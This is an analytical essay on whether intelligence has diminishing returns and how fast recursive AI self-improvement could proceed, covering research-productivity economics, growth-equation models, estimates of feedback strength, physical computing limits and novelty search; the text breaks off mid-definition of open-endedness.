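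The people in these studies also had brains of similar speed and working memory, and about the same number of years to learn. Comparing a town's fastest and slowest runners wouldn't show how useful a car would be. So neither the absence of a threshold among people nor the Swedish plateau shows whether returns continue far beyond the human range.

### Research effort and Moore's law

Science offers a different kind of evidence, because economists can compare the work that goes into research with the progress that comes out. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb use a simple equation:

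growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Dividing spending on research by the wage of a highly skilled worker gives an estimate of the number of researchers. Research productivity is then the growth per researcher.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That rate stayed roughly constant from 1971 to 2014, but the number of researchers needed to maintain it increased eighteenfold.

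| Year | Researchers (1971 = 1) | Growth per year | Growth per unit of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2014 | 18 | 35% | 1.9% |

Research productivity therefore fell by nearly 7% a year, halving about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues also found that productivity fell in medical research and in research on crop yields. For the American economy as a whole, they estimate that it has halved about every 13 years since the 1930s, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

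Whether research productivity fell depends on the units. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold, and the number added per researcher per year rose more than 160,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues use percentage growth instead because economists usually describe a steadily growing economy that way. But it would be misleading to say that researchers achieved less in 2014 than in 1971 without giving the units.

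The equation measures returns to effort more than returns to intelligence. It includes the number of researchers but not their ability, and it is hard to substitute one for the other. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, won a game against more than 50,000 people who voted on each of their moves. More voters of the same strength would probably have helped very little, but a single stronger player might have beaten him.

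Research productivity could fall for reasons unrelated to a limit on intelligence. Rival laboratories may duplicate each other's work, and large teams spend time on coordination. Scientists also have more to learn before they reach the edge of their field. A more intelligent researcher might avoid some of these problems, for example by learning a field in weeks or seeing which experiments aren't worth doing.

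To measure returns to intelligence directly, economists would need to hold the number of researchers constant and vary their ability. Historical records don't allow this, because nobody has ever been able to hire researchers much more intelligent than the best people. The figures are more relevant to plans to run many copies of an AI that is about as good as a human researcher. Based on the chip figures, eighteen times as many researchers would be enough to offset four decades of falling productivity.

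### How growth can continue when good ideas are rare

In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), Jones, one of the economists who produced those figures, explains how growth could continue even though good ideas are rare. He treats an idea as a recipe that combines existing ingredients. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or not, so 2 ingredients allow 4 recipes, 10 allow 1,024, and N allow 2^N.

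Suppose recipes vary randomly in quality, and each extra point of quality makes a recipe about 2.7 times rarer. Someone who tries K recipes can then expect the best to have a quality of about ln(K) + 0.6. Trying more recipes has diminishing returns, because doubling the number adds only about 0.7 to the expected quality of the best one, however many a person has already tried.

But the number of recipes itself grows explosively as people discover new ingredients.

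| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Expected quality of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about a thousand | 7.5 |
| 20 | about a million | 14.4 |
| 40 | about a trillion | 28.3 |

Doubling the number of ingredients roughly doubles the quality of the best recipe. The number of possible recipes grows exponentially with the number of ingredients, but the quality of the best one grows only with the logarithm of the number of recipes, so the two effects cancel out. If researchers increase the number of ingredients by 2% a year, quality also grows by about 2% a year, with no ceiling.

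Jones's model counters the claim that growth must end because ideas are rare, but growth in the model still depends on increasing research effort. The number of ingredients grows at a steady rate because the number of researchers keeps growing. If the number of researchers stopped increasing, economic growth would slow. The two works are consistent, since in both a growing research effort keeps the economy growing.

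The model also assumes that somebody finds the best of all possible recipes. With 40 ingredients, a laboratory testing a million recipes a day would need about 3,000 years to try them all. People can only find the best one by ruling out most combinations without testing them, and some researchers are much better at that than others. Jones's model doesn't measure how well a more intelligent mind could do it, though the gain could be very large in a field where experiments are slow and theory is a good guide.

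### What intelligence needs in order to be useful

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a way to think about this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much one more worker or one more machine would add to output if everything else stayed the same. Amodei suggests asking the same about the "marginal returns to intelligence". An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot. Similarly, a company with plenty of intelligence would gain little from more if something else were holding it back. He lists five such factors:

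- the speed of the outside world, since cells take time to grow and machines take time to run
- the need for data, since physicists can't work out what a particle accelerator would show without running it
- intrinsic complexity, since some systems are too chaotic to predict very far
- constraints from people, such as laws, habits and the need to recruit volunteers for medical trials
- physical laws, such as the speed of light

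A trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks shows how the factors combine. A very intelligent system might design the drug in a day, but doctors would still have to find volunteers and wait several years to see who had a heart attack, so further intelligence would add almost nothing in the short run.

Amodei thinks that intelligence can eventually get around many of these factors, though not physical laws. In the heart trial, for example, researchers might find a substance in the blood that shows within weeks whether the drug works. He guesses that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. That roughly tenfold speed-up is large, but far smaller than the speed-up in the thinking itself.

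He doesn't measure any of the factors, so the tenfold figure is only an informed guess. The list is still useful because it lets people disagree about particulars. Someone who expects much slower progress can name the factor they think intelligence can't get around, and someone who expects faster progress can explain how intelligence might get around it.

### The saturation model

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu turned a similar idea into a mathematical model. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording introduces it with an example from baseball. However intelligent players become, they won't catch every ball, because their arms and legs can only move so fast. More intelligence helps with a given task, but each increase helps less than the one before.

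The model divides the economy into work that people can do purely by processing information and work that needs bodies, machines or physical presence. AI makes the first kind cheaper very quickly. Kording notes that the price of using a language model has been falling by half about every six months. Factories, hospitals and classrooms don't improve nearly that fast.

The key assumption is that intelligence and physical work are complements, meaning each needs the other. Two textbook formulas show how much depends on this assumption. Let I be the amount of intelligence and P the amount of physical work, with P fixed at 1. If the two are complements, output could be 2/(1/I + 1/P). If one can easily replace the other, output could be ((√I + √P)/2)².

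| Intelligence (I) | Output if they are complements | Output if they are substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Without limit | 2 | Without limit |

If physical work stays the same, more intelligence can't raise output above 2 under the first formula, but it can raise output without limit under the second. Returns diminish under both. Kording says the outcome depends on how easily people can substitute intelligence for physical work, which economists could measure but haven't.

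In the model, people move into physical jobs as AI takes over information work. Their wages rise at first, because cheap intelligence makes physical work more productive. Later, wages may fall as more people compete for those jobs. Kording presents this rise and fall as a possibility rather than a forecast. He adds that automation can't lower wages in the model unless the share of workers in physical jobs rises, so governments could watch that share for an early warning.

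A reader commenting below Kording's article identifies its weakest point as the assumption that physical capacity grows slowly whatever happens to intelligence. If poor control software is the main limit on robots, better AI would also increase the amount of physical work done. In the first formula, doubling P doubles the ceiling from 2 to 4. The benefits of intelligence would still level off at any given moment, but the ceiling would keep rising.

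Kording replies in effect that making cars and buildings takes materials and machinery as well as intelligence. That is true, but AI could also help people make materials and machinery faster. The model is convincing about the next few years, when the number of factories and robots can't change much, but much less informative about later years, once AI has had time to help build more of them.

### Why the world looks much the same

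Noah Smith, an economics writer, argued in his newsletter Noahpinion in 2026 that machines are now more intelligent than people in most respects. He mentioned an AI model that had recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. Yet employment has hardly changed, productivity is growing at a decent but unremarkable rate, and there are slightly more long-haul truck drivers than ten years ago.

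Smith considers two explanations. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as government and other friction, which would fit Amodei's list. Others, including Chollet, think that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that in many areas chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly those working in teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. Forecasting contests can test this prediction.

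Smith thinks AI could greatly raise productivity even if it never became much more intelligent than a person, and gives three reasons. One is that anyone with enough money can add more AI by building another data centre, while the number of human minds depends on the birth rate.

AI could also help companies learn skills that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says that nobody fully knows how Zeiss does this, because the knowledge consists of small tricks spread among many employees. An AI with cameras and sensors throughout a factory could notice such tricks and suggest improvements much faster than people can.

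Smith's last reason is what he calls cloud laws, patterns in nature too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but regular enough for a machine to use. Language may be an example, since linguists never found a short set of rules for producing natural conversation, but language models produce it reliably. He wonders whether economics or the behaviour of plasma might have such laws.

Raw intelligence and these abilities are less distinct than Smith suggests. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments, a machine that finds useful patterns no person could find is more intelligent than people in that respect. His argument about copies is more clearly separate from intelligence because it concerns quantity, but for the same reason, the copies face the diminishing returns to effort that Bloom and colleagues measured.

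### More code, but not many more programs

Software is a good place to look for these bottlenecks because AI is very good at writing code and developers leave detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared how much code developers produced with how much software they released. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

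Developers did up to 2.8 times as much coding but made only 1.3 times as many releases. This would make sense if writing code was only one of several steps. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that the code works and fix what goes wrong. If coding takes half the time needed for a release, doing it instantly would only double the number of releases.

The downloads suggest another limit, which is the time people have to try new software. Twice as many programs won't necessarily find twice as many users. Some of the extra releases may also be programs few people want.

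The study shows how a very large improvement in one step can become a much smaller one in the finished product. That gap could narrow as AI takes over checking and companies reorganise. The study is evidence about easier coding more than about greater intelligence. A more intelligent system might choose a better product or find a simple design that needs less testing, without writing more code.

### From apes to humans

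The main historical argument for large returns to intelligence comes from human evolution. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky points out that human brains are only about three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains and are made of similar cells. The two species separated six or seven million years ago, a short time in evolution. Yet humans have built cities and travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees have remained in a few African forests and depend on people to survive.

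The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and babies' large heads make birth dangerous. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection would not have kept enlarging the brain unless each increase brought benefits that outweighed these drawbacks. He infers that returns to intelligence didn't fall off sharply between apes and humans. He sees no reason for them to do so just above the human level, since some limits on brain evolution, such as the width of the birth canal, don't apply to computers.

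One reply is that much of human progress came from culture. People with brains like ours have existed for about 300,000 years, but they began farming only about 12,000 years ago and first reached the Moon in 1969. Their brains didn't grow in between, but the knowledge they passed from one generation to the next did.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich illustrates this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) with European explorers who got lost in places where local people lived well. In 1861 the Burke and Wills expedition ran out of food in the Australian interior. Local people ate nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless prepared properly. The explorers ate it without following the whole method, and Burke and Wills died. They were no less intelligent than the people around them, but they lacked knowledge that had taken generations to accumulate.

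In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantities and causes. On tasks that involved learning from others or understanding what they wanted, the children got about three quarters right and the apes about a third. This suggests that an early human advantage lies in learning from other people, although tests on toddlers can't show how far adult reasoning exceeds that of apes.

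Culture doesn't fully explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because chimpanzees that grow up in human homes don't learn to read or do algebra. Some change in the brain let humans absorb a culture and add to it. Yudkowsky can therefore say that a modest change brought a huge gain, even if the gain took thousands of years to appear.

But such a gain may be possible only once. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that chimpanzees were far worse at developing technology than their brains would have allowed, because evolution had not been selecting them for it. When selection began to favour abilities that mattered for culture, progress was fast because easy improvements were still available. AI developers, by contrast, already work hard to make their systems useful at every stage. Present systems also learn from the written record of human culture from the start, so they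 can't gain access to it a second time.

Machines could improve on the way people share knowledge. A person needs years to learn what a teacher knows, but a developer can copy a trained model in minutes. If human power came mainly from culture, this faster sharing could matter more than a better brain. The difference between apes and humans would then also be weaker evidence of what a more intelligent mind could do alone.

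## How far AI could improve itself

When an AI helps design its successor, the successor may be better at designing the next one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good expected it to cause an intelligence explosion, but the gains could shrink from one round to the next until progress almost stops. The outcome depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

### The growth equation

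Many models describe this feedback with a single equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

- A is how capable AI is, on some scale.
- dA/dt is how fast A is rising.
- k is a constant that sets the overall speed.
- r sets how much a better AI speeds up further improvement.

If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement. If r is higher, the speed more than doubles, and if r is between 0 and 1, it rises but less than doubles. The table shows what happens to A if it starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

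| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 years | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 10 years | 36 | about 22,000 | no value |

When r is 1.5, A passes every finite number before two years are up. The first doubling takes 0.59 years and each later one takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into two years. When r is 1, every doubling takes 0.69 years. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, but A still grows without limit.

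### How duplicated effort and harder ideas determine r

Ord explains how recent models build r from two effects that economists already study. The models start with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A now stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power.
- L is the amount of research labour.
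- λ (lambda) is how much extra labour helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) is how quickly new ideas become harder to find.
- δ (delta) is a constant.

If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the AI. Replacing L with C × A and holding C fixed turns Jones's equation into the earlier one, with

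r = 1 + λ − β

So r is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. In that case, the extra AI labour from each improvement more than makes up for the greater difficulty of finding the next one.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives estimates of 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β in the development of the chess program Stockfish. With these values, doubling the amount of testing speeds up progress by about 31%, but each doubling of efficiency cuts the percentage growth rate by about 28%. If Stockfish could develop itself, so that a doubling of efficiency also doubled the amount of testing, the two effects together would reduce its growth rate by about 6% with each doubling (r = 0.92). Progress would slow gradually.

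Ord points out that a model like this describes an explosion of efficiency rather than intelligence. A company whose AI becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many copies, but the copies needn't be any more intelligent. He regards the model as a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

### Estimates for AI software

Most researchers estimate the ratio λ/β, which some call r. It passes 1 when Ord's exponent does, so researchers can use either to tell whether progress would speed up. The ratio is easier to estimate because, during steady growth, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

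Erdil and colleagues estimated the ratio for Stockfish at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. They used 255 measurements of the program's strength between 2013 and 2024 and the number of tests its developers ran each day. The table gives their results for four other kinds of software.

| Software | Estimate of λ/β | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
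| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of planning) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four middle estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. The data are also poor. Erdil and colleagues had one average rate of improvement for each field, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. They based their figure for SAT solvers on another paper's statement that software had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

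The estimate also depends on the method. Dividing Stockfish's annual growth in efficiency (55%) by its annual growth in testing (23%) gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full data, which is below 1. Erdil and colleagues also reanalysed Bloom's data for the American economy and found a ratio of about 0.25, but only weak evidence that research effort, as measured, had affected productivity at all.

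In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) added language models and again found ranges that extend both above and below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI ran from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if the ratio stayed at those levels after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

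Davidson and Houlden (2025) give a more cautious forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. They guess that such an explosion would have a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. These forecasts aren't independent evidence about the ratio, because they draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024.

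### Faster than exponential, but finite

In the equation with A^r, all growth faster than exponential ends in a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this comes from the form of the equation. If the rate of improvement is instead proportional to A × log(A), A might rise from 10 to 100 in the first year, to 10,000 in the second and to 100 million in the third. The number of zeros doubles every year, but A always remains finite. Growth could follow this pattern if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of AI researchers increased.

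The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but a new model can't help with research until someone has trained it and put it to work. Ord calls the time that one round of this feedback takes the "generation time". If every round takes at least a week, at most 52 can finish in a year. Each round makes a finite improvement, so A is still finite after a year, even if every model is a million times as capable as the last.

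Growth has a vertical asymptote only if infinitely many rounds of self-improvement fit into a finite time. They do if the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a quarter and so on, because the total never exceeds two years. But it isn't enough for the time per round to approach zero. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, a thousand rounds take about 7.5 years, a million take about 14.4, and the total grows without limit.

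Ord proves that an asymptote occurs in this model only if the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements add up without limit. Adding just 1 to A in each generation produces an asymptote if the times shrink fast enough, but even enormous improvements won't produce one if they don't.

Solomonoff gave an example in 1985 that meets both conditions. Suppose AIs do the research that doubles the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. After four years, their speed would be infinite. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent this, and the time needed to build chip factories would slow the doublings much sooner.

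Ord expects the time between generations of AI to have a minimum. Developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but Ord doubts this would help for long if the model stayed the same.

Suppose each generation is 20% better than the last. With one generation a year, A grows by 20% a year. As AI takes over the research and the generation time falls to a month, A grows faster than exponentially, until it is growing almost ninefold a year. If a month is the minimum, this acceleration ends long before any asymptote, and A then grows exponentially at that rate until it approaches a ceiling and levels off.

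Progress could still be dangerously fast. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, ten years of progress would happen in one. Nobody could tell from a few years of measurements whether growth was heading for an asymptote, because that depends on how the feedback behaves at levels not yet reached.

### Why an explosion could stop early

Ord's six ceilings range from the limits of intelligence itself to the faults of the AI that starts the process.

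| What sets the ceiling | Why progress could stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner can lose a game that starts from a bad position. |
| Matter and energy | The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and reaching the others would take a very long time. |
| Silicon chips | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. |
| Neural networks | Another kind of program might make much better use of the same computing power. |
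| Training data | Some skills depend on knowledge that people have never put into words. |
| The first AI | The starting system may have limitations that it can't overcome. |

An intelligence explosion would stop at the first ceiling it met, which might not be the highest. AI systems could also become so large and complicated that further changes did as much harm as good. Two companies that started with different systems might therefore end up at different levels. Ord criticises the common assumption that any AI would be perfectly rational or know everything after such an explosion.

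Some of the lower ceilings could be temporary. An AI that had reached the limit of silicon chips might design a different kind of computer, although people or robots would still have to build it. Progress could therefore come in bursts with long gaps between them.

### What physics allows

Hutter distinguishes two ways for computing power to grow. An inward explosion turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers until no better computer is possible. An outward explosion turns more and more matter into computers until no usable matter is left within reach.

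One limit on better computers is the energy needed to erase information, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961. A box containing a single gas molecule can store one bit, which is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0, whatever it was before. One way to do this is to push a piston in slowly from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half.

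The molecule pushes back with a pressure of k_B × T/V, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and V is the volume. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks by half gives

energy = k_B × T × ln(2)

The second law of thermodynamics implies that erasing one bit at room temperature uses at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, which ends up as heat. A joule can therefore erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

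*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, converts this into a limit on arithmetic. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one loses 8 bits, and intermediate steps lose a few more. At 10 bits per operation, a joule is enough for 3 × 10^19 operations.

| System | Operations per joule |
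|---|---|
| AI chip in 2025 | 10^13 |
| Human brain | 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^14 |
| Landauer's limit at room temperature | 3 × 10^19 |

The figures for the brain assume that it uses 20 watts and performs 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second, a range that Hutter cites. A 1,000-watt chip with the efficiency in the table would match the top of that range but use fifty times as much power as the brain. The limit is about three million times the chip's efficiency and at least 60,000 times the brain's. The comparison with the brain is very rough, since neurons don't do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers.

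Landauer's limit isn't final either. It applies only when a computer erases information, and a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run its steps backwards, could in principle use less energy. Other limits would remain:

- Hans Bremermann calculated in the 1960s that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second.
- Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information fits into a region of a given size and energy. For an object with the size and mass of a human brain, it is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits.
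- Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second and store about 10^31 bits.

A brain or an AI chip performs at most about 10^16 operations a second. Bremermann's and Lloyd's limits are more than 10^30 times higher. Both also store far less than Bekenstein's limit allows: a chip with 200 gigabytes of memory holds less than 2 × 10^12 bits, and the brain holds perhaps 10^15 if each synapse stores a few bits. But a computer running at Lloyd's limit would have to turn all its matter into energy and operate at hundreds of millions of degrees. Nobody knows how to build anything like that, so practical limits will probably matter much sooner.

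These limits apply to computation and limit intelligence only indirectly. A computer with finite memory can run only finitely many different programs, so one of them must be the best by any measure of performance. Knowing the physical limits isn't enough to work out how good that program is or whether anyone could find it.

### Forethought's estimates of the room left

Forethought tried to estimate how much further AI could improve before reaching such limits. It measured progress in effective compute, which includes improvements in software as well as chips. Halving the computing power that software needs for the same result counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Forethought considered three sources of improvement.

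Forethought's estimate of how much more efficient AI software could become starts from human learning. In 2025 it put a lifetime of human learning at about 10^24 operations and assumed that training GPT-6 would take about 10^29. If each operation is equally useful in both, software could become 100,000 times (five orders of magnitude) more efficient just by matching people. Forethought adds another four to ten orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution probably didn't find the best way to learn. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

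Chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude with present methods, and by about six in total before chips reach Landauer's limit. For chip production, Forethought estimates that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise about a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold, which together make about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add nine more.

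| What improves | Total room in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 12 |
| Software and chip technology | 18 |
| Both, plus chip production with energy captured on Earth | 23 |
| Both, plus chip production with all of the Sun's energy | 32 |

Forethought calls this a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The software estimate is the least certain, because most of it depends on a guess about how much better than the brain a learning system could be. The estimates for chips rest on better-established physics, but they assume that people would allow enormous amounts of construction. Forethought deliberately ignores laws, costs and public opposition, any of which could stop progress earlier.

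Having a lot of room to improve also doesn't mean that AI would improve quickly. With r at 0.5, twelve orders of magnitude would take about 40 doublings, each taking 41% longer than the one before. If the first took a year, the last would take more than 700,000 years.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that supporters of an intelligence explosion haven't provided enough evidence for it. He sets a high standard of proof because the claim is extraordinary. For it to be true, the growth of machine intelligence would have to keep accelerating until machines were far more intelligent than people.

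One reply is that growth has accelerated before. Hutter quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. This history makes another jump in the growth rate less surprising. But Hanson describes jumps between steady growth rates, which fits Ord's picture of faster exponential growth better than it fits endless acceleration.

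Thorstad also objects that good ideas become harder to find. The models of self-improvement already include this effect, as β, and their supporters reply that AI labour could grow fast enough to outweigh it. A discovery doesn't itself create more human researchers, but more efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers at once. This growth outweighs the effect only if λ is greater than β, and the estimates leave that uncertain.

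His objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. As with coding and software releases, a huge improvement in one part of AI training may do little for the whole if the other parts stay the same. Similarly, AI can progress by doing the research tasks it can already do more efficiently, or by becoming able to do more of the tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) finds that the weaker of these two kinds of progress determines how fast AI improves in the long run.

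Training runs may also be a bottleneck because they can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, reply that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient and could keep speeding them up. Chan and colleagues add that developers can improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch, but are unsure how much improvement this allows.

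The evidence is mixed on whether computing power would limit AI's ability to improve itself. The limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, but that it might if small experiments can show what will work in large ones. Progress could also depend on building larger models, because some of the best new methods might be of little use without more computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that training efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale.

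Thorstad's remaining objections are that transistors can't keep shrinking, because they are made of atoms, and that exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady improvements in chess, Go and weather forecasting. But the physical limits above suggest that hardware still has a lot of room to improve, and software can improve without new chips. Whether the steady improvements are small depends on the units used to measure them, as Ord showed with Elo ratings. An explosion of AI labour would also require only more research work from the same chips, even if none of the AIs became more intelligent.

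These replies show that an explosion is possible without showing that it is likely. Most depend on quantities that researchers have barely measured, such as how much large experiments matter.

### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether AI progress had begun to sustain its own acceleration. By this they mean that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They multiply three quantities and check whether the result is above 1:

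1. how much efficiency improves when research effort increases
2. how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
3. how much more capable AI becomes when efficiency improves

They assume that efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, because both had been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency raises the score by about 6.5 points. To sustain the acceleration, those 6.5 points must increase research effort 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point.

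The actual figure was probably lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. The company's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency would lead to only a 1.8-fold gain in the next round, and the gains would fade unless people added more researchers or chips.

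This result is sensitive to its assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency gains from 1.5-fold for training small models to tenfold for all methods combined. With a tenfold gain and their other numbers unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and the feedback would already be strong enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

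The feedback seems to be getting stronger. Anthropic tested whether its models could choose a better next step in AI research than human researchers had. Its 2025 models did so half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. These figures come from the company itself, and they measure how much of the work AI does rather than how much faster the field advances.

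Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of its overall pace of research. Its engineers could still be four times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If labour contributes a third of research effort, making it four times as productive multiplies the total by the cube root of four, or about 1.6. Spread over the same 16 points, that is about 3% per point. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback would need five times that.

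## Systems built to keep discovering

The models of self-improvement track a single number, such as the efficiency of AI software. A system that only raises one number has nothing left to do once that number reaches its maximum. Some researchers therefore build systems without a fixed target. These systems vary what they already have, keep the results that are new and useful to build on, and then vary those. A system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from.

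### Novelty search

In an evolutionary algorithm, a computer makes many slightly altered copies of a program, keeps some of them, usually those that come closest to a goal, and alters those again. In 2008 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which keeps the copies that behave differently from earlier ones, whether or not they are closer to the goal.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. A goal-directed search keeps the networks whose robots stop nearest the exit, so it fails if the maze has dead ends near the exit. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) quotes their remark that a deceptive goal misleads a search "by actively pointing the wrong way".

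Suppose a dead end stops one metre from the exit, behind a wall. The real route first leads away from the exit, so a robot that has just started along it stops eight metres away. The goal-directed search keeps the robots that end up in the dead end, and it gets stuck there because any small change that takes them out makes their score worse.

Novelty search scores each robot by the average distance from where it stops to the nearest places where other robots have stopped, regardless of where the exit is. If the three nearest places are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the robot in the dead end, it scores 0.2. If the three nearest to the robot on the long route are 2, 3 and 4 metres away, it scores 3, so the search keeps it. Once many robots have stopped there, only robots that stop somewhere else score well.

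In the harder of Lehman and Stanley's two main mazes, novelty search reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs and goal-directed search in 3. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated the comparison in harder mazes. In the most deceptive maze, goal-directed search and random selection both failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48. A method that rewards robots for departing from the recent trend in behaviour succeeded in 67.

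Novelty search works well here partly because the maze's walls limit where a robot can stop, so a search that keeps trying new places will eventually reach the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall so that robots could wander off in any direction, novelty search rarely succeeded and did little better than goal-directed search. They also had to decide what counted as different, and if they had compared robots by how often their wheels turned, the search might have collected thousands of ways to drive in circles.

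Goals aren't always a hindrance. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) reports competitive results in the same mazes from a method that uses a different environment and reward instead of measuring novelty. So the maze experiments show only that a badly chosen goal can be worse than none.

### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed a formal definition of open-endedness. The team, from Google DeepMind, considers a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs, theorems or ways of playing a game. An observer studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

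- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]
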